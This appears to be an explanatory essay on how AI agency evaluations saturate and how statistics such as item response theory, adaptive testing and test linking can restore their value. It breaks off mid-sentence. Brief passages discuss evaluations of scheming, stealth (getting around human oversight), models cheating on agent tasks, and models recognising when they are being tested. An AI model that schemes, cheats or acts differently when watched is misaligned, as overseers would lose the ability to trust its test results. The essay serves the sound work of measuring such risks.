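# Keeping tests of AI agency and instrumental reasoning informative when models score near the maximum

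## What agency tests measure and why high scores stop being informative

An agency evaluation tests whether an AI model can pursue a goal through a sequence of actions in an environment, such as a command line, a web browser or a toy world of blocks. The model acts, observes the result, and acts again until it finishes or gives up. Developers run these tests to find out how much work they can delegate to a model. Safety researchers run them because a system that can pursue a goal over many steps can also do harm that takes many steps. Many of these tests soon stop being informative. Once the leading models pass nearly every task, the scores no longer show which model is more capable, and someone has to repair or replace the test.

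### An agent that measures, plans and builds

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a model gets a text description of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In the most demanding version, the model must stack them into two towers as close in height as possible, without being told how tall any block is. It can request measurements, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height, so a single reading of an 8-centimetre block is off by more than half a centimetre about half the time. The model must then think of ways to split the blocks, compare them, pick one and build it command by command, while the environment replaces roughly one command in five with a random one.

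The instructions mention that repeated readings help but don't tell the model to take nine. The model has to work out that nine readings cut the typical error to a third, and that the smaller error is worth having because it leads to better towers. Working out which intermediate steps or resources serve a goal is called instrumental reasoning.

Capability is what a model can do when it tries, and propensity is what it tends to choose. The block tasks show how much the two can differ. In spring 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but much worse when measuring was the first step of a larger one. They often stopped measuring too soon, leaving part of their ability unused.

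Everitt and colleagues call the missing quality goal-directedness, the propensity to use one's available capabilities and resources towards a given goal, and they put a number on it:

$$GD = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{capable}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average result of choosing actions at random, and $R_{\text{capable}}$ is the average result the model would get if it used its skills fully. The researchers estimate $R_{\text{capable}}$ by testing each skill alone and then simulating the whole task with the errors they observed. In a simpler task from the same set, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Two randomly chosen blocks have an average combined height of 15 centimetres. If a model's separate skills would get it to 17 centimetres on average and it actually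 averages 16, its goal-directedness is 0.5. A model that measures blocks poorly can still score 1 with a mediocre tower, as long as it fully uses the skills it has.

A test's construct is the trait its designers want to measure, as distinct from the score it yields. In the tower task, the score is the height and the construct is goal-directedness. Evaluators need the extra subtasks and the simulation to infer goal-directedness from height. Most agency tests report only a pass rate. A low pass rate may come from bad arithmetic, bad planning or giving up early, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the pass rate alone.

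### The arithmetic of a near-perfect score

A test's ceiling is the top of its score range, where models of different ability get nearly the same score. Its headroom is the range of ability above today's best models over which the test can still tell models apart. A saturated test has almost no headroom left.

Suppose one model's true success rate on a certain kind of task is 97% and another's is 99%. The first model fails three times as often. If a job requires succeeding at 50 such tasks in a row and failures are independent, the first model completes the job about 22% of the time and the second about 61%. Yet a test of 100 tasks often fails to show this difference. The expected number of failures is three for the first model and one for the second, so the weaker model will tie with or beat the stronger one by chance in about 22% of such comparisons.

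How large would the test have to be? The usual standard asks for a 5% significance level (a one-in-twenty risk of announcing a difference where none exists) and 80% power (a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference that does exist). For two true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of tasks each model must attempt is then roughly

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

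For 97% and 99%, this comes to about 765 tasks per model. Few agency tests are nearly that long, because each task needs its own working environment and checked solution.

Statisticians often compare success rates using odds, the ratio of successes to failures, or log-odds, the logarithm of that ratio. At 97% the odds are about 32 to 1 and at 99% they are 99 to 1, so the stronger model's odds are about three times the weaker's. The table below assumes that harder tasks reduce both models' odds by the same factor, which leaves the gap in log-odds unchanged. In each row, the odds are the previous row's odds divided by about 7.4.

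| Weaker model's success rate | Stronger model's success rate | Gap in percentage points | Tasks needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 99% | 2 | about 765 |
| 81% | 93% | 12 | about 125 |
| 37% | 64% | 27 | about 50 |
| 7% | 20% | 12 | about 120 |
| 1% | 3% | 2 | about 715 |

Every row compares the same two models, but the tasks differ in how often the models fail them. In the middle of the range, 50 tasks give as much information as 765 do elsewhere in the table. Writing the hardest tasks possible is a risky response to saturation, as the last row shows, because a test that every model fails is about as uninformative as one that every model passes.

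The formula treats the two models' results as unrelated, but an evaluator who gives both models the same tasks can compare them task by task. In the best case, where the weaker model also fails every task the stronger one fails, this reduces the figure of 765 to a little under 400. A more serious problem is that harder tasks are not guaranteed to preserve the gap in log-odds. The simplest item response models assume that they do, and real tasks can violate this assumption.

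Faulty tasks make scores near the maximum even less informative. If the grading code for two tasks in a hundred rejects correct solutions, a model that solves every task correctly scores only 98%, and a model that scores higher may have done so by learning the grader's quirks. The two faulty tasks account for little of the result when a model fails fifty tasks, but they may account for most of the failures when it fails only three.

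### How common saturation is

In the broadest survey, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 widely used text-based benchmarks. For each one, they divided the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. They converted this ratio, $R$, into an index, $S = \exp(-R^2)$, which approaches 1 as the top models become indistinguishable. Twenty-nine benchmarks reached 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9. At an index of 0.7, the gap between first and fifth place is only about 0.6 standard errors.

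The "nearly half" figure is sensitive to how Akhtar and colleagues computed uncertainty. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of each test's size, so a test of 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. Using the actual sizes would lower the index of every benchmark whose top scores differ. When they tried this, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation classes. The survey is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many have passed a given threshold. The index also ignores how high the scores are. A benchmark on which five models are bunched together at 30% would count as highly saturated, though Akhtar and colleagues use a separate term, stagnation, for leaders bunched well short of the ceiling.

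Some of their findings go against common practice. Keeping the test questions secret made no visible difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to settle the matter. Of the benchmarks over five years old, 55% were saturated, against 43% of those under two, but this trend is weak enough to be chance. Larger tests were less saturated, but the index's formula includes test size, which partly explains that result. The sample includes some recent agent tasks alongside tests of knowledge, coding and long documents, so the figure describes language-model testing in general more than agency tests in particular.

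Akhtar and colleagues also argue that saturation need not be a fault. If five models score near the top of a valid test, they may all have mastered the skill, in which case the test has measured them correctly. Saturation becomes a problem when people keep using the test to rank those models.

### Where instrumental reasoning stands

Tests of instrumental reasoning are at an earlier stage. The most developed set is in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026). It includes eleven challenges that measure situational awareness, defined as how well a model reasons instrumentally about itself, its environment and its deployment. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of the 11, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had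 almost 100% success on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, but inconsistent results on others.

Later reports show which way results moved but give no total score. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, rates that model above Gemini 3.1 Pro on situational awareness but below the level at which the company would start to track it as a risk. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes Google's October safety report on that newer, stronger model. Google says there that it cannot rule out that Argon, without safeguards, is approaching the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness together. Stealth here means the ability to reason about human oversight and get around it.

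A ceiling would matter more here than on a coding test, because these challenges support a safety argument. Phuong and colleagues wanted a way to rule out harm from scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend. They argue that a model that fails the challenges almost certainly lacks the ability to cause severe harm that way. A model that passes may never scheme, but its developer can no longer argue that it is incapable of such harm and needs another argument, most likely about what the model tends to do.

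### Behaviour that almost never appears

Tests of propensity have a separate limit at the bottom of the scale. Suppose a model cheats in none of 300 test runs. A model that cheats in 1% of runs would still produce this result about 5% of the time, so the evaluator can rule out only rates above roughly 1%. In general, zero cases in $n$ runs rule out only rates above about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean runs. A test of ordinary size therefore cannot distinguish a model that never cheats from one that cheats once in 100,000 runs, even though the second model would cheat about a hundred times a day if it were given ten million jobs daily.

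Some reported rates are already near zero. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that work at a command line, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of successful cheating fell to 0% and its rate of attempted cheating to 0.4%, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing security flaws* (2026). Counting attempts as well as successes helps for a while, because attempts are more frequent and can still be compared when successes fall to zero. But if the next model's true rate of attempts were 0.2%, an evaluator would need nearly 12,000 runs of each model to show the improvement by the standard used above.

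Making tasks harder does not solve this problem. Lengthening a task can produce more failures of skill, though the longer task may not test the same skill. To elicit more cheating, a researcher has to change the situation, for example by tightening the deadline or making cheating easier, and the rate under pressure may not predict the rate in ordinary use. A model may also show no cheating because it recognizes the test. The model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash describes the model as observant enough to tell when it is in a testing environment. Mowshowitz finds such awareness much higher in Argon, though the evidence is mixed on how much it affects the results.

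### The repairs and the question they share

The most common fix for a test with scores near the maximum is a harder edition. In Google DeepMind's August model card, four models scored between 78% and 87% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and between 5% and 21%, in the same order, on Terminal-Bench 3.0. The best model's odds of success were about twice the worst model's on the old edition and more than four times on the new one, so the gap in log-odds more than doubled. The new tasks may simply be better at distinguishing these models, or they may require something that the old ones did not. The card's labels are consistent with the second explanation, since it lists version 2.1 under agentic terminal coding and version 3.0 under general agent capabilities.

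*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) notes that the time and cost of building and verifying harder tasks also make it difficult for test builders to keep up with the models. Adaptive tests save some of that effort by matching tasks to the model's level. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate ability and difficulty together, can place old and new tasks on one scale. The evaluator METR expresses difficulty as the time a human expert needs, although its own task suite has begun to saturate. Other researchers keep the same goal and add distractors, which are material or options that draw the model away from it. Test builders can also get more information from existing tasks by giving partial credit for how far a model got or how well it did the work, or by reading the transcript, the full record of its reasoning, messages and tool use.

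Each of these can spread the scores out again, but it must still be shown that the test measures the same thing. For example, five blocks can form two towers in 15 ways, and twenty blocks in more than half a million. A twenty-block version would lower scores and separate strong models, but much of the new spread would come from skill at searching through combinations. Whether a model measures each block carefully, which Everitt and colleagues set out to learn, might hardly affect its score.

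## Item response theory: putting models and tasks on one scale

A pass rate depends on the tasks as much as on the model. A model that passes 90% of an easy test might pass 20% of a hard one, and neither figure predicts its score on a third. Designers of school and aptitude tests had the same problem with students, and in the 1950s and 1960s Frederic Lord, Georg Rasch and others developed item response theory (IRT) to deal with it. IRT puts the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item (a single scored task or question) on the same scale. The difference between the two determines the test-taker's chance of passing the item.

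### The two-parameter model

The simplest version of IRT sets the log-odds that a model passes a task equal to $\theta - b$, where $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has log-odds of zero, or a 50% chance of passing. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, the odds are 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance. At three units above, the chance is 95%.

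Tasks also differ in how sharply the chance of a pass rises with ability. The two-parameter model captures this with a second number for each task, its discrimination $a$:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a(\theta - b), \qquad P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

If one model's ability is one unit below a task's difficulty and another's is one unit above, their chances of passing are 38% and 62% when the task's discrimination, $a$, is 0.5, and 5% and 95% when $a$ is 3.

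Discrimination matters for results like the Terminal-Bench scores in Google DeepMind's model card. Extra difficulty alone subtracts the same amount from every model's log-odds, so it cannot explain why the gap between the best and worst models more than doubled on the harder edition. The two-parameter model can fit this change by giving the new tasks more than twice the discrimination of the old ones, but a good fit does not prove that both sets of tasks measure the same trait.

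Other versions drop or add parameters. The one-parameter or Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination. The three-parameter model adds a floor $c$ for lucky guesses, about 0.25 on a four-option question, and the four-parameter model adds an upper limit $d$:

$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

An agent that has to produce a working program can rarely pass by guessing, so $c$ is usually near zero in agency tests. The upper limit is more relevant to these tests because it covers failures that no amount of ability prevents, such as a crashed environment or a grader that sometimes rejects correct work. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared all four versions on safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* and chose the two-parameter model. The rest of this section uses that model unless otherwise stated.

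A drawback of letting discrimination vary between tasks is that their order of difficulty can then depend on which model takes the test. Suppose one task has $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, and another has $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$. A model with ability 0 passes the first task 12% of the time and the second 50% of the time, so the first is harder for it. A model with ability 3 passes them 98% and 82% of the time, so it finds the second harder.

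Evaluators estimate the abilities, difficulties and discriminations from a table of passes and failures, with a row for each model and a column for each item. They use software to find the values that make the observed table most probable. Because only differences between $\theta$ and $b$ affect the predictions, evaluators have to choose the scale's zero and unit, usually by setting the average ability of the models in the table to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly defines ability as performance within a particular benchmark domain and testing protocol, and warns against reading it as general intelligence.

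That paper also points to a shortage of test-takers. The precision of an item's parameters depends mainly on how many test-takers attempted it, and AI evaluations often have far more items than models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain that with so few models, an item can happen to separate the stronger ones perfectly from the weaker ones, which makes the estimate of its discrimination grow without limit. They prevent this with priors, which are assumptions about plausible values that the software combines with the data.

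### Item information

An item's information is a measure of how precisely its result locates a model's ability. For a pass-fail item it equals the squared slope of the probability curve divided by the variance of the outcome, a general formula that Newsom (2025) gives in a set of lecture notes:

$$I(\theta) = \frac{P'(\theta)^2}{P(\theta)\,(1 - P(\theta))}$$

The slope of the two-parameter curve is $P' = aP(1-P)$. Substituting this and cancelling gives

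$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(1-P)$$

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total.

For an item with $a = 1.5$, when ability equals difficulty, $P$ is 0.5 and the information is $2.25 \times 0.25 = 0.56$. When ability is three units higher, $P$ is 0.989 and the information is 0.024, so about 23 such items provide as much information as one whose difficulty equals the model's ability. An evaluator needs about 20 items at the model's level, or about 455 items three units below it, to reach a standard error of 0.3.

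| Discrimination | Ability equals difficulty | 1 unit above | 2 units above | 3 units above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| 1.5 | 0.563 | 0.336 | 0.102 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 2.250 | 0.407 | 0.022 | 0.001 |

The most discriminating items give the most information about models whose ability is near the items' difficulty, but that information falls fastest as models improve. When ability is three units above difficulty, the least discriminating item in the table is the most informative. A test builder who keeps only the items that best separate today's models will therefore get a test that works very well for a while and then saturates abruptly.

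The general formula also shows how much information faulty grading removes. If a grader rejects 2% of correct solutions, so that $d$ is 0.98, the item with $a = 1.5$ loses about 4% of its information when ability equals difficulty, and about 65% when ability is three units above difficulty.

### Adaptive testing as an algorithm

If an item's value depends on the model taking it, different models should take different items. An adaptive test does this in a loop:

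1. Start with a provisional ability, usually the average of earlier models.
2. Compute the information of every unused item at the current estimate and choose the item with the most.
3. Run the model on that item and score the result.
4. Estimate the ability again from all results so far.
5. Stop if the standard error is below a chosen limit or the budget is spent. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Suppose a bank contains items of every difficulty, all with $a = 1.5$, and the evaluator starts from a prior on the model's ability with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model passes a first item of difficulty 0, and its estimated ability rises to 0.49. It then passes an item of difficulty 0.49, which raises the estimate to 0.87, and fails an item of difficulty 0.87, which lowers it to 0.57. After these three items the standard error has fallen from 1 to 0.62, and about 16 more well-matched items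 would reduce it to 0.3.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues used this loop to follow language models during training in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025). In one demonstration, they stopped each test when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. That took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through. They also found that adaptive testing delayed saturation. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, one model's accuracy on 500 random questions levelled off late in training, while its estimated ability on 500 adaptively chosen questions kept rising. Both sets came from the same benchmark, so the gain came from making better use of its difficult questions.

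An adaptive test keeps choosing items that the model has about an even chance of passing, so weak and strong models alike may pass about half. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of adaptive testing for an AI agent, cautions that the pass rate on the chosen items may not resemble the rate on the full benchmark. So evaluators have to report the model's estimated ability, or use it to predict the full benchmark score.

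Step 2 also doesn't account for task content. If the hardest tasks in an agency test all involve web browsing, a strong model will be tested mainly on browsing. Quotas for each type of task prevent this but reduce precision somewhat. Testing agents this way can also be slow, because the loop must wait for each result before choosing the next task, and a single agent task can run for hours.

### Linking an old test to a harder one

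Suppose an evaluator calibrates an old test on last year's models and a harder one on this year's. Each calibration puts its zero at the average of its own models, so a $\theta$ of 0.5 means different things on the two scales. If both tests include some of the same tasks, those tasks can serve as anchors. Their difficulties should agree once the evaluator allows for a shift and a change of unit:

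$$b_{\text{new}} = A\,b_{\text{old}} + B$$

Suppose three shared tasks have difficulties of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 on the old scale and −1.5, −0.7 and 0.1 on the new one. The spacing between them shrinks from 1 to 0.8, so $A$ is 0.8 and $B$ is −1.9. Abilities convert by the same rule. A model at 0.5 on the new scale is at $(0.5 + 1.9)/0.8 = 3.0$ on the old one, even if it never attempted the rest of the old test.

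Real anchors never agree this closely, and anchors from a saturated test are especially weak. Suppose 20 new models of known ability attempt a shared task with $a = 1.5$. If the task's difficulty equals their ability, the standard error of its difficulty estimate is 0.3. If every model is three units above it, nearly all of them pass and the standard error is 1.4. The evaluator needs shared tasks that were hard for the old models and are still not trivial for the new ones.

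Anchors can also leak into training data. New models then pass the leaked tasks more often than their ability warrants, and linking the scales places both the models and the new tasks too high. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses a linked capability scale to compare AI prices across generations of benchmarks. Because anchors can leak, it tests them first and checks for contamination by refitting the scale with a new set of anchors.

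Evaluators can instead link two tests by running the same models on both. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) audited this kind of link between the two versions of METR's task suite, which measure the length of task a model can complete. The slope relating the versions on a logarithmic scale ranged from 1.13 to 1.28, depending on which model the audit left out. Every slope was above 1, so the revision stretched the scale as well as shifting it. The audit estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take roughly 23 to 31 shared models, even under favourable assumptions about noise. It recommends choosing shared models or tasks in advance to cover the whole range of scores.

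School testers reserve "equating" for the strictest kind of link, which makes two tests' scores interchangeable. The reference handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) lists its requirements, including that both tests measure the same construct under the same conditions and that test-takers have no reason to prefer one test. A deliberately harder edition breaks the last requirement, since a weak model would fail almost everything on it. Such an edition can still be linked by vertical scaling, which Briggs's *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt* illustrates by placing third-grade and fourth-grade mathematics tests on one scale. Vertical scaling also requires the tests to measure the same construct, but the arithmetic of $A$ and $B$ will produce a link even when they don't.

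### What a perfect score leaves open

Converting pass rates to $\theta$ makes differences near the maximum look larger. On items of equal difficulty and discrimination, the step from 97% to 99% covers about as much of the scale as the step from 50% to 75%. But the uncertainty also grows. On 100 items with $a = 1$, the standard error is 0.2 at a score of 50% and about 0.6 at 97%. In the one-parameter model, $\theta$ depends only on the number of passes, so two AI models that tie on the same test still tie after the conversion.

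A perfect score is the extreme case. The likelihood of passing every item is

$$L(\theta) = \prod_j \sigma(a_j(\theta - b_j))$$

Each factor rises towards 1 as $\theta$ grows, and none ever falls. The likelihood therefore has no peak, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite.

Software avoids this by adding a prior on ability, but the prior determines how high the estimate goes. Suppose a model passes all 20 items on a test where every item has $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0$. Under a normal prior with mean 0, its most probable ability is 1.8 if the prior's standard deviation is 1, 2.6 if it is 2, and 3.6 if it is 5. The results alone support only a lower bound. A model with an ability below about 1.2 would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score.

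*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates ability using a prior, partly because the estimate then stays finite when a model passes every item. But according to *Educational Measurement*, such estimates are too low, on average, for test-takers above the mean, such as the strongest models.

*Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* makes a common-sense argument for giving a perfect scorer a finite ability estimate: nobody would have given the test to someone for whom it was irrelevant, so the scorer is probably only a little above its range. This is plausible for a pupil whose teacher chose the test, but much less so for a new AI model, which developers often run on old benchmarks because earlier models have scores there. *The Price of Intelligence* uses a different prior, centred on the average capability of models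 released in the same month. A model's estimate therefore depends partly on its release date when its test results are imprecise.

The same thing happens at the other end of the scale, where Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no calibration model solved all get practically the same maximum difficulty. Stronger models soon reach these items, and the existing calibration doesn't show which are harder. New results can separate them, so the test still has headroom there. IRT can make better use of the headroom a test has, but once a model passes everything, only new tasks can create more. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a system that generates new prompts near a model's limit and places them on an existing difficulty scale. Doing the same for agent tasks would take more resources.

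### Whether the scale has equal units

Suppose one model generation raises $\theta$ from 0 to 1 and the next raises it from 1 to 2. We can treat these gains as equal only if $\theta$ is an interval scale, on which equal differences represent equal amounts of the thing measured. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, explains why a count of correct answers is not an interval scale when the questions differ in difficulty, so a rise from 15 to 20 may not represent the same gain as a rise from 25 to 30.

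The case for equal units is strongest in the one-parameter model. With $a = 1$, a one-unit gain in ability multiplies the odds of passing by 2.7, for any item and any starting ability. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists a hypothetical IRT capability score as an example of an interval scale.

The objection is that the data fit other scales equally well. Define a new ability $\xi = e^{\theta}$ and a new difficulty $\delta = e^{b}$. The one-parameter model becomes

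$$P = \frac{\xi}{\xi + \delta}$$

and every predicted probability stays the same. But abilities of 0, 1 and 2 have become 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the second gain is now almost three times the first. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) reports both positions, including Lord's argument from 1975 that any order-preserving transformation gives an equally valid model. Psychometricians remain divided. When Adroher, Prodinger and colleagues (2018), in *All metrics are equal, but some*, reviewed the literature, they found some researchers holding that only Rasch models give interval scales, some that all IRT models do, and some that none do.

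Insisting on the Rasch model would not solve the problem, because real data often fail to fit it. Test builders can improve the fit by deleting the items that fit poorly, but *Educational Measurement* warns that this can narrow the construct the test measures. In an agency test, the deleted items might be the ones that require something besides general coding skill.

The choice of scale can change practical conclusions. Ballou found that estimates of how much schools and teachers add to pupils' learning shifted when the analysis used only the order of the scores. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses chess to raise the same problem for AI. Elo ratings, like $\theta$, are logarithmic in the odds, so steady progress in Elo is exponential progress in the odds of winning.

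Equal gains in log-odds can also differ greatly in practical value. Multiplying the odds by 2.7 takes a model from 50% to 73%, or from 99% to 99.6%. If a job requires 50 successes in a row, the first improvement leaves it practically impossible, while the second raises the chance of finishing from about 61% to 83%. An evaluator can safely report which model has the higher $\theta$ and how often each should pass a particular kind of task, since neither claim depends on the choice of scale. A claim that progress in agency is speeding up does depend on it, and needs a further argument that equal differences in $\theta$ represent equal differences in agency.

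### Accuracy and ability as rival theories

Most AI evaluations report accuracy instead of using IRT. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that this choice already commits the evaluator to classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error that averages zero. Capability is then the model's expected pass rate on this kind of task, with every task counting equally, whereas in IRT it is a hidden quantity that produces the passes and failures.

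Item response theory can rank models differently than accuracy does. In the two-parameter model, the maximum-likelihood estimate of ability weights each pass by the item's discrimination. Suppose a test has two items of difficulty 0, one with $a = 2$ and the other with $a = 0.5$. A model that passes only the first has an estimated ability of 0.86, and a model that passes only the second has −0.86, though both have an accuracy of 50%. The weights don't depend on difficulty, so among models that take the same items, passing a hard item raises the estimate no more than passing an easy one of equal discrimination. Difficulty matters when models take different items, because the same pass rate on harder items implies a higher ability.

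Jo and Wilson compared the theories on seven open-source models and eight tasks from two language benchmarks, using several phrasings of each question. The rankings mostly agreed, but IRT separated the models more clearly and needed fewer questions. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task but a lower estimated ability on sarcasm, which Jo and Wilson attribute to the category questions being harder. That comparison is valid only if the difficulties of both tasks are on one linked scale. The experiment shows that the choice of theory can change an evaluator's conclusions, but Jo and Wilson do not present it as evidence that either theory is correct.

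Accuracy has the advantage of reflecting people's reasons for choosing the tasks. *Educational Measurement* observes that simple sums can directly reflect the judgment of the experts who decided how many items of each kind to include, and that statistical weights may depart from that judgment. For example, if a task checks whether an agent keeps to its goal after an interruption, and success on it correlates weakly with success on the other tasks, IRT will give it a low discrimination and a small weight, even though the designer may have considered it the most important task on the test. Accuracy is also easy to compute and explain, and Jo and Wilson acknowledge the view that developers need a quick working tool more than a theory. They reply that such a tool still relies on assumptions, which cause problems when people reuse its scores for larger claims.

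Latent ability is a better basis than average scores for comparing models that take different tests. Hambleton and Jones (1993), in *Comparison of CTT and IRT*, explain that a person's true score is lower on a difficult test and higher on an easy one, while ability stays constant across tests of the same construct. Averages are especially misleading when some results are missing, as when developers run their strongest model only on the hardest tasks. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) simulated this kind of problem and found that rankings based on simple averages became unreliable as data became sparser and items varied more in difficulty, while IRT recovered the correct ranking. However, the simulated data came from the two-parameter IRT model, which the paper acknowledges favours IRT.

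Both theories treat a model's unexpected failures as random noise. Jo and Wilson argue that AI models violate this assumption, because their failures shift systematically with phrasing, sampling settings and surrounding context. They also discuss a source of variation specific to agents, which is how much computation the agent chooses to spend on a task. A model may fail because it stopped early, and a single $\theta$ would record this as low ability. They suggest modelling the amount of computation separately, with a parameter for each model's tendency to deliberate.

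Another of their alternatives, the cognitive diagnostic model, suits tasks that combine several skills. It replaces the single ability with a list of skills that a test-taker has or lacks. In one version, a test-taker with every skill a task requires passes unless it slips, and a test-taker missing any of them passes only by a lucky guess. The block-stacking task of Everitt and colleagues has roughly this structure, since making a good pair of towers requires measuring carefully, searching through combinations and building reliably. An evaluator could use such a model to find out which skill a test-taker lacks, but would first have to specify correctly which skills each task requires.

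## What it means for a harder test to measure the same thing

Linking two tests cannot show that they measure the same trait, so evaluators need other evidence that a harder test still measures the original trait. This is a question of construct validity, which Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring what Matters* as how well a benchmark score supports claims about what the benchmark targets. They reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts and found that only 53% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. They recommend that developers who revise an older benchmark document the changes, explain how these improve validity, and report results on both versions.

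The psychologist Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test. For example, scores on a harder coding test might be good evidence of how much programming a model can take over but poor evidence of how strongly it pursues goals.

### Irrelevant difficulty and missing content

Messick describes two main threats to validity. Construct-irrelevant variance arises when scores depend on something outside the construct. For example, convoluted wording in a history exam lowers the marks of pupils who know the history but read poorly. Construct underrepresentation arises when a test leaves out part of the construct. For example, if the construct includes an agent's ability to return to its goal after an interruption, a test without interruptions does not measure that ability.

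Irrelevant content can also make a test too easy for some test-takers. Messick's example is a reading passage that some pupils already know well. An AI model has a similar advantage if a task's solution was in its training data.

Test builders can make tasks harder by using longer documents, larger environments or stricter output formats, but these changes don't necessarily require more of the trait being measured. Bean and colleagues found that 21% of benchmarks require specific output formats, which can themselves be difficult for models. Harder tasks also tend to take longer, which makes a test more likely to underrepresent the construct. Messick saw a conflict in practical tests between examining a complex task in depth and covering the whole construct. In 100 hours of testing, an evaluator can run 200 half-hour tasks or 10 ten-hour tasks, and 10 tasks cover few kinds of goal.

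### Two equally persistent models

Suppose an agent must find a key hidden on a map. It has to keep searching until it finds the key and remember where it has already looked. If these two requirements are independent, its chance of passing is the probability that it keeps searching multiplied by the probability that it remembers. Suppose two models each have a 0.95 probability of continuing to search, but one has less memory. A larger map requires more memory, so that model is less likely to pass.

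| Version | Model | Persistence | Memory | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small map | Both | 0.95 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Large map | First | 0.95 | 0.60 | 57% |
| Large map | Second | 0.95 | 0.85 | 81% |

The gap between the two models on the large map reflects memory and does not measure goal pursuit, although the larger map appears to have fixed the test. By the usual statistical standard, about 56 tasks per model are enough to detect the gap, whereas no number of small-map tasks would separate the models. A one-parameter item response model would place the second model about 1.15 units above the first.

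The large map also makes the test worse at measuring persistence. For persistence $p$, with memory $m$ known exactly, the general formula for item information gives

$$I(p) = \frac{m^2}{pm(1 - pm)}$$

For the first model, the information about persistence falls from 17.5 per task on the small map to 1.5 on the large one. The evaluator would need about 12 large-map tasks to learn as much as from one small-map task, because most of the model's failures on the large map are failures of memory. A test builder who wants more headroom for measuring persistence has to make it harder to keep going, perhaps by adding dead ends, while keeping the demands on memory low.

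### Measurement invariance and how to test for it

Measurement invariance is the condition that test-takers of equal ability have equal chances on an item, whatever group they belong to. For item $j$, ability $\theta$ and group $g$,

$$P(Y_j = 1 \mid \theta, g) = P(Y_j = 1 \mid \theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and } g$$

where $Y_j = 1$ means a pass. An item that violates this condition shows differential item functioning (DIF).

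The condition allows groups to differ in ability, and so in their overall pass rates. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) studied how 81 models responded to HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful or forbidden output. Models available only through their developers averaged 0.78, and models with downloadable weights averaged 0.51. But after matching models on ability, the researchers found no item with significant differential item functioning (DIF) between the two groups.

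*Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) explains how a second trait, $\eta$, can cause DIF:

$$P(Y_j = 1 \mid \theta, g) = \int P(Y_j = 1 \mid \theta, \eta)\, f(\eta \mid \theta, g)\, d\eta$$

Here $f(\eta \mid \theta, g)$ is the distribution of the second trait among members of group $g$ with ability $\theta$. In the map example, $\theta$ is persistence and $\eta$ is memory. If one developer's models have better memory than another's at the same level of persistence, the large-map tasks will show DIF between the two developers' models.

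The Mantel–Haenszel method is a standard test for DIF. The evaluator sorts models into bands of similar ability, compares the two groups' odds of passing within each band, and pools the results into one odds ratio:

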